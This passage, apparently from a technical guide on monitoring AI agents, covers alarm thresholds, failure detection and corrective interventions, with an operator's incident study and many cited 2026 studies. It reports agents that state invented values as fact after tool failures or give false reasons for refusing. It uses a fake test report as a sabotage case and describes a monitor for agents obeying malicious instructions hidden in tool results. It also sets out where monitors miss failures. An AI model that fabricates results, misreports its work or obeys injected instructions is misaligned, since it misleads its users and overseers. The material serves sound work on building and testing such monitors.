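|---|---|---|
| The production machine behaved differently from the development machine | 1 | A missing standard command made a protective script report every tool as unavailable |
| The code relied on a false assumption | 4 | A component looked for a file in three places, all wrong, and ran without its filter for five days |
| A program discarded an error or its cause | 5 | A used-up quota reached the operator only as "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" |
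| A model or backup routine produced false content | 4 | After a failed model call, a job sent leftover headings as a weekly review |
| Someone skipped a step, or a diagnostic tool had no access | 8 | A finished job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule |

Wu estimates that a person reading the assistant's output discovered about 70% of the failures, for example by noticing that a digest looked shallow. Unit tests found almost none, partly because a bug that a test catches never becomes a silent incident. Wu now spends 30 minutes a week reading the output as a user would. A language model also reviews the previous day's output. It has found real faults, including an invented claim, but it once reported that a text was cut off when only the sample it reviewed was.

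Wu asked whether the checks in place beforehand could have caught the first 15 incidents. None could have done so fully, and two could have given partial warning. In 12 cases, nobody had thought to check the relevant property. Wu judges that the checks added afterwards would at least partly block a repeat of 13 of the incidents.

All these figures describe one system with one operator. Wu classified the incidents together with Claude, which had also helped build the system and drafted the paper, and no independent reviewer checked the categories. The 70% may reflect an unusually attentive user. The study also includes only failures that someone eventually found, so the longest silent failure may have lasted more than 60 days.

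### How an error message became an industry report

In one incident, a nightly job used a model to summarize about 290 notes and then asked a model to look for connections between the summaries. It went wrong as follows:

1. One note contained an invalid character that had come from a web page.
2. The character crashed the function that was writing the request to the model, so the request broke off partway.
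3. The server rejected the incomplete request with an "HTTP 400" error.
4. The job's logging function printed the error to the same output stream as the summaries. The calling script saved everything in that stream, so the store of summaries filled with error messages.
5. The second model, looking for a common theme, wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models, and there was no such crisis.
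6. The system sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

The server reported the failure correctly, but the script kept only the error text and passed it on as data. The most important fix was to send diagnostic messages to a separate error stream.

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025, unusable tool results. The model never answered dishonestly when the result had the status "error", but when the status was "ok" and the value was blacked out, 45.3% of its answers either presented a value as real or gave a false reason for refusing. Requiring the model to write "OK" or "FAILED" before each answer cut dishonest answers across all types of failure from 14.1% to 0.9%.

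An agent can only report a failure it detects, and incomplete data may look complete. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four agents in 2,100 runs with planned tool faults. The agents stated false results as fact in 17.3% of all runs, and in 38.3% of the runs where a tool returned only a partial result. For example, one agent received half the rows of a table and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750.

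Telling the agents never to invent values lowered the overall rate to 13.7% but didn't help with partial results. A second model that monitored the agents helped only a little, because it started checking only after a visible error. The monitor never acted in 224 of the 324 runs with a partial-result fault.

The harness can sometimes add a warning when a tool's response lacks one. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) gives the example of an interface that returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, which the agent then presents as "the records". If the tool also returns the total, the harness can compare it with the number of records returned and mark the result as incomplete.

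### How an agent muted itself

The 13-hour incident began with the name of a file, HEARTBEAT.md. At the time, OpenClaw regularly prompted the model to read this file and follow its instructions. If nothing needed attention, the model was supposed to reply HEARTBEAT_OK. OpenClaw discarded messages containing only this code so that routine checks wouldn't disturb the user.

Just after dealing with an alert, Wu's agent wrote "task complete" notes into HEARTBEAT.md, apparently treating it as an ordinary notes file. OpenClaw's documentation called it "just a normal file" that the agent could edit on request. But once the file had content, it activated the heartbeat instructions. For the next 13 hours, the model answered every message from the user with HEARTBEAT_OK, which OpenClaw discarded each time.

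A process heartbeat, a step timer and a log of model calls would all have looked healthy. To catch this failure, a monitor has to check what reaches the user, for example by raising an alarm if no reply arrives within ten minutes of the user's message.

Wu's system now blocks the agent from writing to the file, and Wu applies the same rule to every file that controls how the system runs. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, OpenClaw no longer reads HEARTBEAT.md while it runs, and its scheduled checks use the code NO_REPLY to avoid sending a message. Because a code can still suppress messages, checking that replies arrive is still worthwhile.

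### Keeping the monitor alive

A monitor needs an independent check on whether it is running. Wu's watchdog script crashed on an invalid character and stayed down for seven days. It had an alarm for its own errors, but a quirk of the Mac's old command shell disabled the alarm. The watchdog now updates a file whenever it runs, and a separate job checks the file's age. That job should preferably run on another machine, since a power failure would stop both programs if they ran on the same one.

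The alert also needs a route that doesn't depend on the part that has failed. When the gateway that carried the assistant's messages went down for nine hours, three safeguards failed. A quiet-hours filter blocked both alert channels, including the one for emergencies. Another program logged a warning but alerted nobody, and a restart script reported success without checking that the gateway worked. Wu now requires gateway failure alerts to use a channel that the gateway can't take down.

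Alerts should also stay out of the agent's conversation history. In another incident, the system stored an alert as an ordinary assistant message. When the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model responded to the alert and told the user to change a security setting on the Mac.

A monitor must distinguish "nothing found" from "not allowed to look". The 60-day failure involved backups to an external drive. Wu tested and rejected six explanations before finding in the Mac's log that a security rule was denying scheduled programs access to the drive. The same rule had blocked the diagnostic tools, and the system recorded their empty output as normal. A check therefore needs a separate result for "could not check", much like the "unknown" result for a delayed payment, and the summary must include it. One of Wu's reports gave an all-clear because it counted failed checks but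 not those that had crashed.

Other monitors, like completion checks, should only observe. One of Wu's audit programs also corrected differences between the planned and actual job schedules, and a bug in it created duplicate entries three times. Safeguards can cause failures too. A function that Wu added to retry failed operations stopped 20 scripts partway through.

The only way to know that a check works is to cause the problem it is supposed to detect. Wu does this for every new check and then undoes the damage. During one such test, a new check passed even though the problem was present. The program that ran the checks was reading their code from the wrong field, so for months 67 checks had been running an empty command, which always succeeds.

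For an agent monitor, similar tests could look like this:

| Check | Sabotage | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Step time-out | Run a command that sleeps past the limit | An alarm within the promised time |
| Loop detector | Have a test agent repeat a failing call | An alarm at the set number of repeats |
| Completion check | Submit a report of passing tests without running them | The harness rejects the report |
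| Delivery check | Discard all replies to a test account | An alarm through a second channel |
| Check on the monitor | Stop the monitor | An alarm from the independent job |
| Access to evidence | Remove the monitor's permission to read the database | "Could not check" instead of "passed" |

The operator should run these tests on a copy of the system or a test account, and confirm that the alarm reaches a person, because an alarm can be logged without reaching anyone. A successful test shows that a check can fire, but measuring its recall requires injecting many faults. Repeating the tests after every change to the harness or the monitor is worthwhile, because a renamed field or a new permission rule can disable a check that used to work.

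## Setting alarm thresholds and testing the detector

Most of the monitors described so far produce a score, and the operator has to choose the threshold that sets off an alarm. The right threshold depends on what the alarm triggers, how often runs fail and how long runs last.

### Choosing a threshold from costs

Let p be the probability that a run has failed, C_false the cost of disturbing a healthy run, and C_miss the cost of leaving a failed run alone. Acting costs (1 − p)·C_false on average, and doing nothing costs p·C_miss. Acting is therefore cheaper when

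p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

Suppose a reminder delays a healthy agent by one minute but saves a stuck agent an hour. The monitor should then send the reminder whenever the probability that the agent is stuck exceeds 1/61, even if the agent is probably fine.

Suppose a run should take ten hours and nobody would notice a failure before the end. Killing the run while it is healthy means repeating all the work so far, and leaving it alone after it has failed wastes the remaining hours.

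| Action | C_false | C_miss | Act when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a reminder | 1 minute | 60 minutes | 1.6% |
| Kill the run after 1 hour | 1 hour | 9 hours | 10% |
| Kill the run after 5 hours | 5 hours | 5 hours | 50% |
| Kill the run after 9 hours | 9 hours | 1 hour | 90% |

The threshold also changes if a failed run does damage. If cleaning up a wrong result would take another 20 hours, C_miss after nine hours is 21 hours and the threshold drops to 9/30, or 30%.

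The rule assumes that the monitor has only one chance to decide whether to act. A monitor that checks again in five minutes loses little by waiting, so it often makes sense to collect more evidence before taking an irreversible action.

### Why a reminder may not be cheap

The 1.6% threshold holds only if the reminder always rescues a stuck agent and never harms a healthy one. If it rescues only one stuck agent in ten, it saves six minutes on average instead of 60, and the threshold rises to 1/7, or 14%. If it also derails 5% of healthy agents, losing an hour each time, C_false rises to four minutes and the threshold rises to 4/10, or 40%.

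Reminders can do much more harm than that. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict whether an agent would fail. Its AUROC was 0.94 on held-out tasks. When the predicted chance of failure exceeded 60%, the harness either undid the agent's last action or added a warning to the history. On 100 research questions, the warnings cut MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to 35–37%, Qwen-3-8B's from 57% to about 50%, and GLM-4.7's from 70% to 67%. Nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent was already on course to succeed.

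Vasudev and colleagues suggest a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, run with and without the intervention. Let r be the share of failing runs that the intervention rescues and d the share of successful runs that it ruins. If p is now the failure rate across all runs, the success rate changes by

p·r − (1 − p)·d

which is positive when p > d/(r + d). This is the cost rule again, with d in place of C_false and r in place of C_miss. In a pilot on simulated household tasks, p was 89%, r about 12% and d about 56%. The threshold was therefore 82%, and the formula predicts a gain of about 4.5 percentage points. On the full set of 202 tasks, the best version gained 2.8 points. A 50-task pilot with an 11% success rate contains only five or six successes per pass, so the estimate of d was very rough.

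Vasudev and colleagues tried six alarm thresholds from 0.4 to 0.9 with Qwen-3-8B on the research questions, and none made intervention improve the results. The best threshold reached 54%, compared with 57% without any intervention.

### When failures are rare

The cost rule needs the probability that a flagged run has really failed, which is the monitor's precision. Take a monitor with a recall of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, watching 10,000 runs:

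| | 5% of runs fail | 1% of runs fail |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 500 | 100 |
| Failed runs flagged | 350 | 70 |
| Healthy runs flagged | 475 | 495 |
| Precision | 42% | 12% |

If 1% of runs fail, a run that triggers an alarm has a 12% chance of being a failure. That is enough to justify a harmless reminder, but not to kill a run after nine hours, which requires a 90% chance. To reach that precision at the same recall, the monitor must flag no more than about one in 1,270 healthy runs.

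A yes-or-no alarm also mixes strong and weak evidence, so a separate threshold for each action helps here too, as with accrual detectors.

### When runs are long

A false-alarm rate per step says little about the rate per run. If a monitor has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one in a healthy run of 1,000 steps is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

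A monitor might flag only 2% of healthy 20-step runs. To flag no more than 5% of healthy 1,000-step runs, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.005% per step.

Steps in a run are seldom independent. An unusual but healthy run may set off ten alarms while most runs set off none, so false alarms affect a smaller share of runs than they would if steps were independent. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows that if each of n checks has a false-alarm chance of p, the chance of at least one false alarm in the run is between p and n·p, capped at 100%. For the 1,000-step run, that range is 0.1% to 100%, so the operator has to measure the actual rate.

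False alarms also add up across retries. If a harness attempts a task ten times and each healthy attempt has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, 40% of tasks will produce at least one. An operator who pays for each review should set the false-alarm budget per item reviewed, whether that is a run or a task with all its retries.

### Calibrating on healthy runs

Like Dubey, Huang and colleagues set the alarm threshold from the highest score in each healthy run, and they give an exact rule for it. The operator sorts the highest scores from n healthy runs that played no part in building the monitor. If α is the alarm budget, meaning the share of healthy runs that may trigger an alarm, the threshold goes just above the value in position

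k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 healthy runs and a 5% budget, k is 95. If a new healthy run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places among the 99 old scores and itself. It triggers an alarm only if it lands in one of the top five, so the chance is at most 5%.

That 5% is an average over all the sets of healthy runs the operator might have collected. A particular set may contain unusually low scores and give a threshold that is too low. For 95% confidence that the true rate is within the budget, the operator needs at least

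n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − α)

healthy runs. This is 29 for a 10% budget, 59 for 5% and 299 for 1%. The reasoning is simple for 59 runs, with the threshold at the highest score seen. If more than 5% of healthy runs scored above that level, the chance of seeing none of them in 59 tries would be below 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. The limit of one false alarm in 1,270 runs would take about 3,800 healthy runs. With the bare minimum, a single odd run sets the threshold, which can make recall very low.

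The runs also have to be independent. Ten runs of 59 steps each count as ten cases, and repeated attempts at one task don't count separately. One of Gao's tests had only 23 independent healthy cases, so the procedure set no threshold. Its false-alarm rate was zero for that reason, and reporting the rate as a success would have been misleading.

A good AUROC doesn't guarantee a usable alarm. Suppose eight of 100 healthy runs score higher than every failed run, and the other 92 score lower. The AUROC is 0.92, but any threshold that flags fewer than 8% of healthy runs catches no failures.

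Gao found a similar result with a monitor that uses an agent's internal activations to predict whether the agent will obey a malicious instruction hidden in a tool result. The monitor's AUROC was 0.922 for single attempts, but with the threshold set for 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once in ten attempts.

In the same test, other versions of the monitor with a 10% budget flagged 18.7% to 20.0% of healthy cases. If the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution, the version at 18.7% had only about a 0.2% chance of missing its budget by that much, so the distributions probably differed. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), which calibrates a robot monitor this way, warns that worn hardware or drifting sensors also break the guarantee. For agents, the equivalent is a new model,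 tool or prompt. Dubey's monitor, for example, lost its calibration after a change of model.

### Calibrated probabilities do not limit false alarms

"Calibrated" can also mean that scores match the probability of success, so that, for example, 30% of the runs that score 0.3 succeed. The cost rule only works if scores have this property, but the property doesn't limit false alarms. If 30% of all runs succeed, a monitor that gives every run a score of 0.3 is perfectly calibrated, but an alarm at scores below 0.4 would flag every healthy run.

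Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, built a method that turns step-by-step scores into an alarm with a budget. After each step, a simple classifier estimates the chance g that the run will succeed, using all the scores so far. If π is the overall success rate, the evidence of failure is

M = (1 − g)/g · π/(1 − π)

For example, if half of all runs succeed and g has fallen to 0.25, then M is 3, meaning these scores are three times as likely in a failing run as in a successful one. The alarm threshold comes from the highest M in each healthy calibration run.

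On a set of research questions with a budget of 40%, Sadhuka and colleagues compared three rules:

| Rule | False-alarm rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Flag a run when its estimated chance of success falls below 0.4 | 60% | 84% |
| Set the threshold from the highest raw score in each healthy run | 12% | 36% |
| Set the threshold from the highest M in each healthy run | 31% | 78% |

Combining the scores over time more than doubled recall within the budget, but few operators could tolerate 31% false alarms. On a set of mathematics problems, stopping flagged runs saved 16% of the tokens but reduced accuracy from 57% to 49%.

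### Sharing an alarm budget

An operator can also set thresholds based on the number of alarms people can review. With 2,000 runs a day and time for 40 reviews, the monitor can flag at most 2% of runs. If four detectors share that limit, allowing each to flag 0.5% of runs keeps the total within 2%, even if they never flag the same run. Detectors whose mistakes do less damage can have larger shares.

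A team with a small budget can run a cheap detector on every run and send only the flagged runs to a more expensive judge model. For example, if the cheap detector flags 90% of failures and 20% of healthy runs, and the judge then flags 80% of the failures and 5% of the healthy runs sent to it, the combined recall is 72% and the false-alarm rate is 1%, assuming their errors are independent. At a 1% failure rate, precision is 42%, and only about 21% of runs go to the judge.

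It is again optimistic to assume that the judge's errors are independent of the first detector's. If both tend to misclassify the same healthy runs, the false-alarm rate could be as high as 5%. The judge also can't catch failures in runs the first detector doesn't flag. For example, a judge that reviewed only runs flagged by Dubey's monitor would miss slow goal drift, which that monitor doesn't detect. Sending the judge a random 1% of unflagged runs gives it some chance of finding such failures and helps estimate how many the first detector misses.

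### Planted faults and natural failures

To measure recall and delay, a tester needs to know which runs failed and when, and the easiest way to know is to plant the faults. The benchmark in *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) makes tools return errors, delays replies by about 15 seconds, forces repeated calls or sends a call to the wrong tool. It logs each fault's type and place separately, as an answer key for scoring the detector. An alarm before the fault is a false alarm, and the time from the fault to the first alarm after it is the detection delay.

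A planted fault doesn't always make a run fail, because the agent may recover or never use the corrupted result. *SSCBench* (2026) plants faults only in tasks the same agent has already solved without a fault, and it separately reports runs in which the agent never used the affected fact. Without these rules, a tester could blame the fault for a task the agent would have failed anyway, or count a harmless fault as a failure the detector missed.

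When faults are planted at a set rate per step, longer tasks tend to contain more of them, so a detector that merely flagged long runs would look good. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) sets a fault rate for each tool step. At a rate of 0.3, with independent faults, a three-step task has a 66% chance of at least one fault and a ten-step task has a 97% chance. The benchmark uses the same random seeds for every method, which makes the comparison between methods fairer, but longer tasks are still more likely to contain a fault.

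Natural failures are a harder test, as the results for Dubey's monitor showed, and they lack a clear starting point. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 natural failures in multi-agent systems, using AI tools to annotate them. The fault often entered before the step that human annotators had marked as decisive, so a monitor that raised the alarm at the true start could seem to have fired too early. In most of these runs, the history already contained evidence that could have been used to stop the failure.

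Planted faults are good for measuring detection delay and comparing versions of a detector. Estimating recall in production requires natural failures from the same kind of work, including some from runs that no monitor flagged.

A late alarm shouldn't count as a full success. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), which tests robot monitors, counts a detection only if the first alarm comes no later than the failure.

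### Splits by task and by model

PrefixGuard's test data contained no new tasks, so its scores may partly reflect which tasks are hard. Vasudev and colleagues avoided this problem by splitting their data by task, using 158 tasks for training, 19 for tuning and 21 for testing.

Overlap between training and test data needs checking, although it doesn't always inflate the results. Gao found that 207 of the 969 test requests in one published dataset also appeared in its training data. On the other 762, the monitor's recall at the 5% setting was 71%, compared with 72% on the full test set.

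To check whether the monitor will still work after the next model upgrade, the tester splits the runs by model, training and calibrating the monitor on runs from some models and testing it on runs from another.

### Simple rules to beat

A detector's score means little without the score of a rule that ignores what the agent does, such as interrupting it at random. In Vasudev and colleagues' test with Qwen-3-8B, the success rate was 51% with the trained model's interruptions and 49% with random interruptions at the same rate. Never interrupting before step 5 gave 53%. With only 100 questions, these differences may be due to chance, but they give no sign that the trained model's timing helped much, despite its AUROC of 0.94.

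The obvious simple rule for identifying failed runs is to flag long ones. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) tested how much of a monitor's apparent performance such rules can explain. Its dataset, SILENT-Bench, contains runs in which an agent serves a simulated airline or retail customer. Each run is labelled a success or failure based only on the final state of the database, so a polite closing message doesn't affect the label.

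### Finding the step that decided a failure

SILENT-Bench locates the decisive step by replay instead of human judgment. Each task comes with a list of correct database changes. The replay first applies these to a fresh database to get the target state. It then goes through a failed run, checking after each step whether the remaining correct changes could still produce that state. If the agent cancels the wrong reservation at step 4 and nothing on the list can restore it, step 4 is decisive.

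Only 66 of 596 failures (11%) had a step that made the goal unreachable. The share was 36% of failures on airline tasks and 2% on retail tasks. In the other 530 failures, the goal was still reachable when the run ended, and the agent had typically given up or handed the customer to a person. The dataset labels the point where the agent gave up as the decisive step, but this is only a convention.

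The convention makes it easy to get a high score. In three sets of runs by Llama models, a rule that always picked the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time, while a method based on the model's activations was right 12% to 53% of the time. GPT-4o, used as a judge, also did worse than the rule because it tended to pick an early cause.

The judge's errors came partly from how the decisive step was defined. When Naagarajan and Streif told another judge model that giving up counted as the decisive step, its accuracy on one set rose from 41% to 85%, still below the rule's 88%. On 38 failures with a step that replay could verify, the best position rule was right 44% of the time, about the same as random guessing at 42.5%. Random guessing is right this often because many of the runs are very short.

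Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend reporting how much a method improves on the best position rule. On one set of failures in an older benchmark, Who&When, a method called RAFFLES scores 52%, compared with 16% for always naming the first step. But on another set, the best result in the original Who&When paper was 9%, below the 12% from always naming the last step.

The share of failures with a decisive step also depends on the setting. Replay found one in 87% of failures in a set of telecom tasks but in only 8% of a coding agent's failures. The coding agent's figure rose to 52% when "recoverable" required only that the correct patch could still be applied, whether or not the tests would then pass.

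### Detecting failure from activations

The main detection test used 660 runs by Llama-3.1-8B, of which 64 succeeded. The monitor reads the activations in the model's last layer just before each action, a list of 4,096 numbers. From successful runs only, it learns the mean and standard deviation of each number. The score for a step is

z = √(average of ((value − mean) / standard deviation)²)

If there were only three numbers, and they were 1, 2 and 2 standard deviations from their means, z would be √((1 + 4 + 4)/3), or about 1.7. The run's score is the highest z among its steps.

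| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Judge model | 0.433 |
| Similarity of the text to successful runs | 0.551 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.640 |
| Repeated calls and repeated text | 0.670 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 |
| Activations | 0.787 |

The activation monitor clearly beat transcript length and text similarity. Its lead over step count is less certain, because the 95% intervals overlap (0.708 to 0.857 for activations, 0.652 to 0.777 for steps) and the planned significance tests didn't include that comparison. After a correction for transcript length, the activation monitor's AUROC was 0.679.

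Run length also predicted failure inconsistently. Failed airline runs tended to be longer than successful ones, but failed retail runs were slightly shorter, and length had an AUROC of 0.456 there. The activation monitor scored about 0.79 in both domains.

Many failed runs included a tool error, which a much simpler check could find. On 73 failures without a tool error, drawn from a slightly different set of runs, the activation monitor's AUROC fell to 0.624, with an interval of 0.523 to 0.720. That is only slightly better than chance, and operators need such a monitor most for these failures.

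Most of these agents stopped early, so there were few loops to detect. Only 27% of failed runs contained any repeated call or repeated transition between tools, compared with 14% of successful runs.

The judge, Mistral-Small-24B, labeled 99% of the runs as failures, so Naagarajan and Streif ranked runs by the probability it assigned to failure. This ranking produced the AUROC of 0.433, with an interval of 0.358 to 0.501 that just includes chance (0.5). The judge had the transcript but no access to the database, and some successful runs end in the same polite handover as failed ones. The result comes from one small model with one prompt, though Advani's larger comparison of judges also found weak results on customer-service runs.

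When a Qwen model replaced GPT-4o as the simulated customer, the text monitor's AUROC fell from 0.805 to 0.547, while the activation monitor's rose slightly, from 0.781 to 0.810. A text monitor's performance with simulated users may therefore be a poor predictor of its performance with real ones.

The activation result has limits too. The agent succeeded in only 10% of runs, so there were few healthy examples. The 660 runs came from four passes over the same tasks, so when the monitor scored a successful run, its reference data could still include other successes on the same task. Only operators who can read the model's activations can use the monitor.

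On a smaller set of runs, Naagarajan and Streif combined activations with text similarity and tool errors. With the threshold set for 10% false alarms, this monitor caught 63% of failures with 98% precision, but 87% of the runs in the set had failed. At the same recall and false-alarm rate, precision would be 25% if 5% of runs failed and 6% if 1% did. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using the scores to decide which runs a person reviews first.

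## Responding to an alarm: correction, rollback, restart and escalation

Once a monitor raises an alarm, the harness can send the agent a message, return it to an earlier state, restart it with an empty history, or hand the task to a person. Each response usually takes more resources than the one before it, and each needs some preparation.

| Response | What it costs if the agent was fine | What it needs |
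|---|---|---|
| Corrective message | Some tokens, and possibly a distraction | A specific diagnosis |
| Rollback to a checkpoint | The steps since the checkpoint | Matching copies of the history and the files, and no irreversible action since then |
| Restart with a fresh history | Everything the agent learned during the run, and any unsaved work | The task, the saved work and a record of actions outside the system |
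| Hand-over to a person | The person's time, and the wait | A paused agent, a summary and somebody who is available |

A hung agent can't read a message, so the harness first has to kill the stuck call and add an error to the history in place of the result. If the harness itself is stuck, as in the Codex hang, a separate process has to restart it and reload the saved history.

### Correcting the agent while it runs

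Nanda and colleagues built Wink, a correction system for Meta's coding agent. While the agent works, a second model reads the run so far at regular intervals. If it finds a problem, the harness adds instructions, hidden from the user, to the agent's history. In one case, the user had asked for a particular code-review tool, but the agent started reading the changes itself. The harness added an instruction to call the tool, and the agent did so.

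To find out how common such problems were, Nanda and colleagues ran model-based classifiers on about 42,800 production runs from a five-week period. They then compared two models.

| Problem | All runs | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not following instructions | 16.0% | 18.7% | 13.2% |
| Repeated tool-call failures | 14.0% | 11.0% | 11.1% |
| Unrequested changes | 6.6% | 6.6% | 5.2% |
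| Loops | 5.2% | 2.2% | 3.6% |
| At least one of these | 29.2% | | |

Opus 4.5 followed instructions better but looped more often. The classifiers had to reach a precision of at least 80%, so some of the flagged runs were probably healthy.

Wink intervened exactly once in each of 5,194 runs, and a judge model classified the agent as recovered in 90.9% of them. In another 5,360 runs, Wink intervened several times, and the recovery rate was 79.1%. The judge model counted a recovery if, in the 15 steps after an intervention, the problem did not return and the agent made clear progress. It did not check whether the agent completed the task.

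Nanda and colleagues examined cases in which the agent didn't recover. The most common reason, in 37% of cases, was that the agent ignored the instructions. In 22% it stopped too early, and in 19% a tool or the code editor had a fault, which advice to the agent may not fix.

### Why recovery rates need a control group

A recovery rate of 90.9% doesn't show that the messages worked, because some of the agents would have recovered anyway. Nanda and colleagues noticed that some had already recovered by the time a delayed message arrived. Grouping the runs by number of interventions also makes the 90.9% figure look better, because if the first message fails, Wink is likely to intervene again, and the run then counts in the second group. The recovery rate for both groups together is 84.9%.

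False alarms also inflate the recovery rate, so a worse monitor can appear more effective. Suppose a monitor raises 100 alarms, 60 of them about healthy agents, and 10 of the other 40 agents recover by themselves. Even if the corrective messages have no effect, 70 of the 100 agents will seem to have recovered.

Nanda and colleagues also ran two tests with a control group. In the first, Wink checked a random subset of runs without sending messages. It found problems in 18.6% of its checks on those runs, compared with 15.1% on runs where it did send them. The reported p-value of 0.00003 is too small because the calculation treats every check as independent, although each run had more than five checks on average.

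The second was a 15-day A/B test that split live traffic in half.

| Measure | Change with Wink | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tool calls that failed | −4.2% (from 5.29% to 5.07%) | 0.0096 |
| Tokens per session | −5.3% | 0.003 |
| Interventions by engineers per session | −4.2% | 0.014 |
| Running time per session | −4.3% | 0.073 |

The first three changes are statistically significant. They are small partly because they are averages over all sessions, most of which had nothing to correct. This is the best evidence that Wink helps in production, but the test didn't measure whether the agents completed more tasks or wrote better code.

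*Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used a more direct control. It took 200 runs at the point where its system was about to send a message and continued each twice from the same state, once with the message and once without. Neither copy received any further help.

| | With the message | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered within ten steps | 121 (60.5%) | 67 (33.5%) |
| Recovered only in this copy | 66 | 12 |
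| Had the better final score | 74 | 25 |

Of the 121 agents that recovered with help, 55 also recovered without it. In 101 of the 200 pairs the final scores were the same, so recovering from the immediate problem often made no difference to the result. Some of the 25 cases where the message seemed to do harm probably happened by chance, because the agent samples its actions and two unaided copies would also differ.

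An operator can get similar evidence by randomly withholding the message from some flagged runs and comparing the final results. About 50 runs in each group give an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as 33.5% against 60.5% at the 5% significance level. Detecting a rise from 35% to 40% under the same conditions takes about 1,500 runs in each group.

### When the agent didn't need help

Sentry, a system built by Ji and colleagues, prompts the agent for a valid action if it produces one in an invalid format. If the agent is looping, stalled or reasoning without evidence, Sentry sends a diagnosis and up to five lessons from earlier recoveries. It stores a lesson only after checking that the agent recovered.

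On WebShop, a simulated online store, agents scored an average of 0.170 without help and 0.468 with Sentry. When Ji and colleagues removed the step that decides whether the agent needs help, the agent received guidance at every check and the average score fell to 0.136, lower than with no help at all.

Constant reminders also lowered the score. In a separate test on new tasks, Sentry scored 0.364 with a fixed set of lessons that it showed only when the agent was failing. When the whole set was also kept in the agent's history, the score fell to 0.296.

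AgentGuard, which Ji and colleagues reimplemented for comparison, uses fixed rules to warn an agent when more than 25% of its actions are invalid, more than 75% make no progress, or it repeats the same fruitless action three times in a row. In one shopping task, a warning that nothing was changing got the agent out of a search loop. In another, the agent was correctly selecting product options, but this didn't change the page, so AgentGuard sent the same warning. In response, the agent left the page, lost its selections and bought the product without them.

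Ji and colleagues tested these systems on four benchmarks covering online shopping, tasks in everyday apps, bug fixing and recorded web tasks. The first four results columns show scores, and the last shows token use relative to running without help.

| | WebShop | AppWorld | SWE-bench Lite | Mind2Web Replay | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.170 | 25.6% | 0.20 | 0.420 | 1.00 |
| AgentGuard | 0.258 | 25.1% | 0.22 | 0.450 | 1.24 |
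| Wink | 0.264 | 27.6% | 0.18 | 0.370 | 1.01 |
| Sentry | 0.468 | 38.5% | 0.30 | 0.736 | 1.54 |

Wink's results here were mixed, but they came from a reimplementation in which a 9-billion-parameter model did both the task and the monitoring. It also sent only four intervention messages on SWE-bench Lite and seven on Mind2Web Replay. Sentry's gain on SWE-bench Lite was five more solved tasks out of 50. Part of its gain on WebShop came from fixing invalid actions, since the score fell from 0.468 to 0.297 without that repair. With a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, Sentry still raised the WebShop score from 0.192 to 0.531.

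### Rolling back to a checkpoint

A corrective message leaves the agent's earlier mistakes in its history. A rollback removes them, but the checkpoint has to include both the history and the files. Restoring only the history leaves edits in the files that the agent has no record of, while restoring only the files leaves a history that describes edits that no longer exist.

The checkpoint also has to predate the decisive error. Zhao, Li and colleagues found that this error tends to come early in a run, so going back five steps from an alarm near the end would often leave it in place. Keeping many checkpoints takes space, however, and *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that saving an agent's state takes more resources as its context grows. If several agents work on the same data, undoing one agent's changes may also require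 changes to the others' work.

Dubey tested rollback on 55 runs that had ended with a wrong answer. The harness returned each run to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts, then let it continue. The agent tried again without an added message in the control condition and with one in the others. Dubey repeated each condition three times.

| Added to the history after the rollback | Wrong runs corrected | Model calls per correction |
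|---|---|---|
| Nothing (control) | 16% | 14.7 |
| The name of the check that failed | 45% | 6.4 |
| A general instruction to check the work | 36% | 5.8 |
| The finding, including values | 36% | 8.1 |
| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% | 7.2 |
| An adaptive policy | 21% | 10.6 |

The control shows that luck on a second try accounts for 16 of the 45 percentage points. Only the result for naming the failed check (p = 0.0005) remains significant after correcting for testing five alternatives. The more detailed message corrected fewer runs, even though it contained the correct total in 26 of the 55 cases.

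Across all 120 runs, naming the failed check raised the success rate from 52% to 73% and added about one model call per run. It broke no correct runs, because the checks had not flagged any of them. This is the main difference from the trial by Vasudev and colleagues, where warnings based on predicted failure disrupted many agents that were on course to succeed.

Rollback can't fix a fault outside the agent. In a smaller test with 25 live runs and planted faults, a retry corrected four of five runs in which the agent had drifted from its goal. When the tools were broken, retrying produced the same bad result. The harness stopped the looping runs after 10 steps instead of 30, which saved money but didn't complete their tasks.

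### How Erlang supervises processes

OTP, the set of libraries that comes with Erlang, is built around restarting failed processes by fixed rules, an approach programmers call "let it crash". Vinoski's *Let It Crash Except When You Shouldn't* quotes a blunt version from Joe Armstrong's doctoral thesis: "If you can't do what you want to do, die." Nine Nines' *Don't let it crash* (2017) describes the approach as writing code for the normal case, letting the runtime log most errors, and having a supervisor restart the failed process from a clean state.

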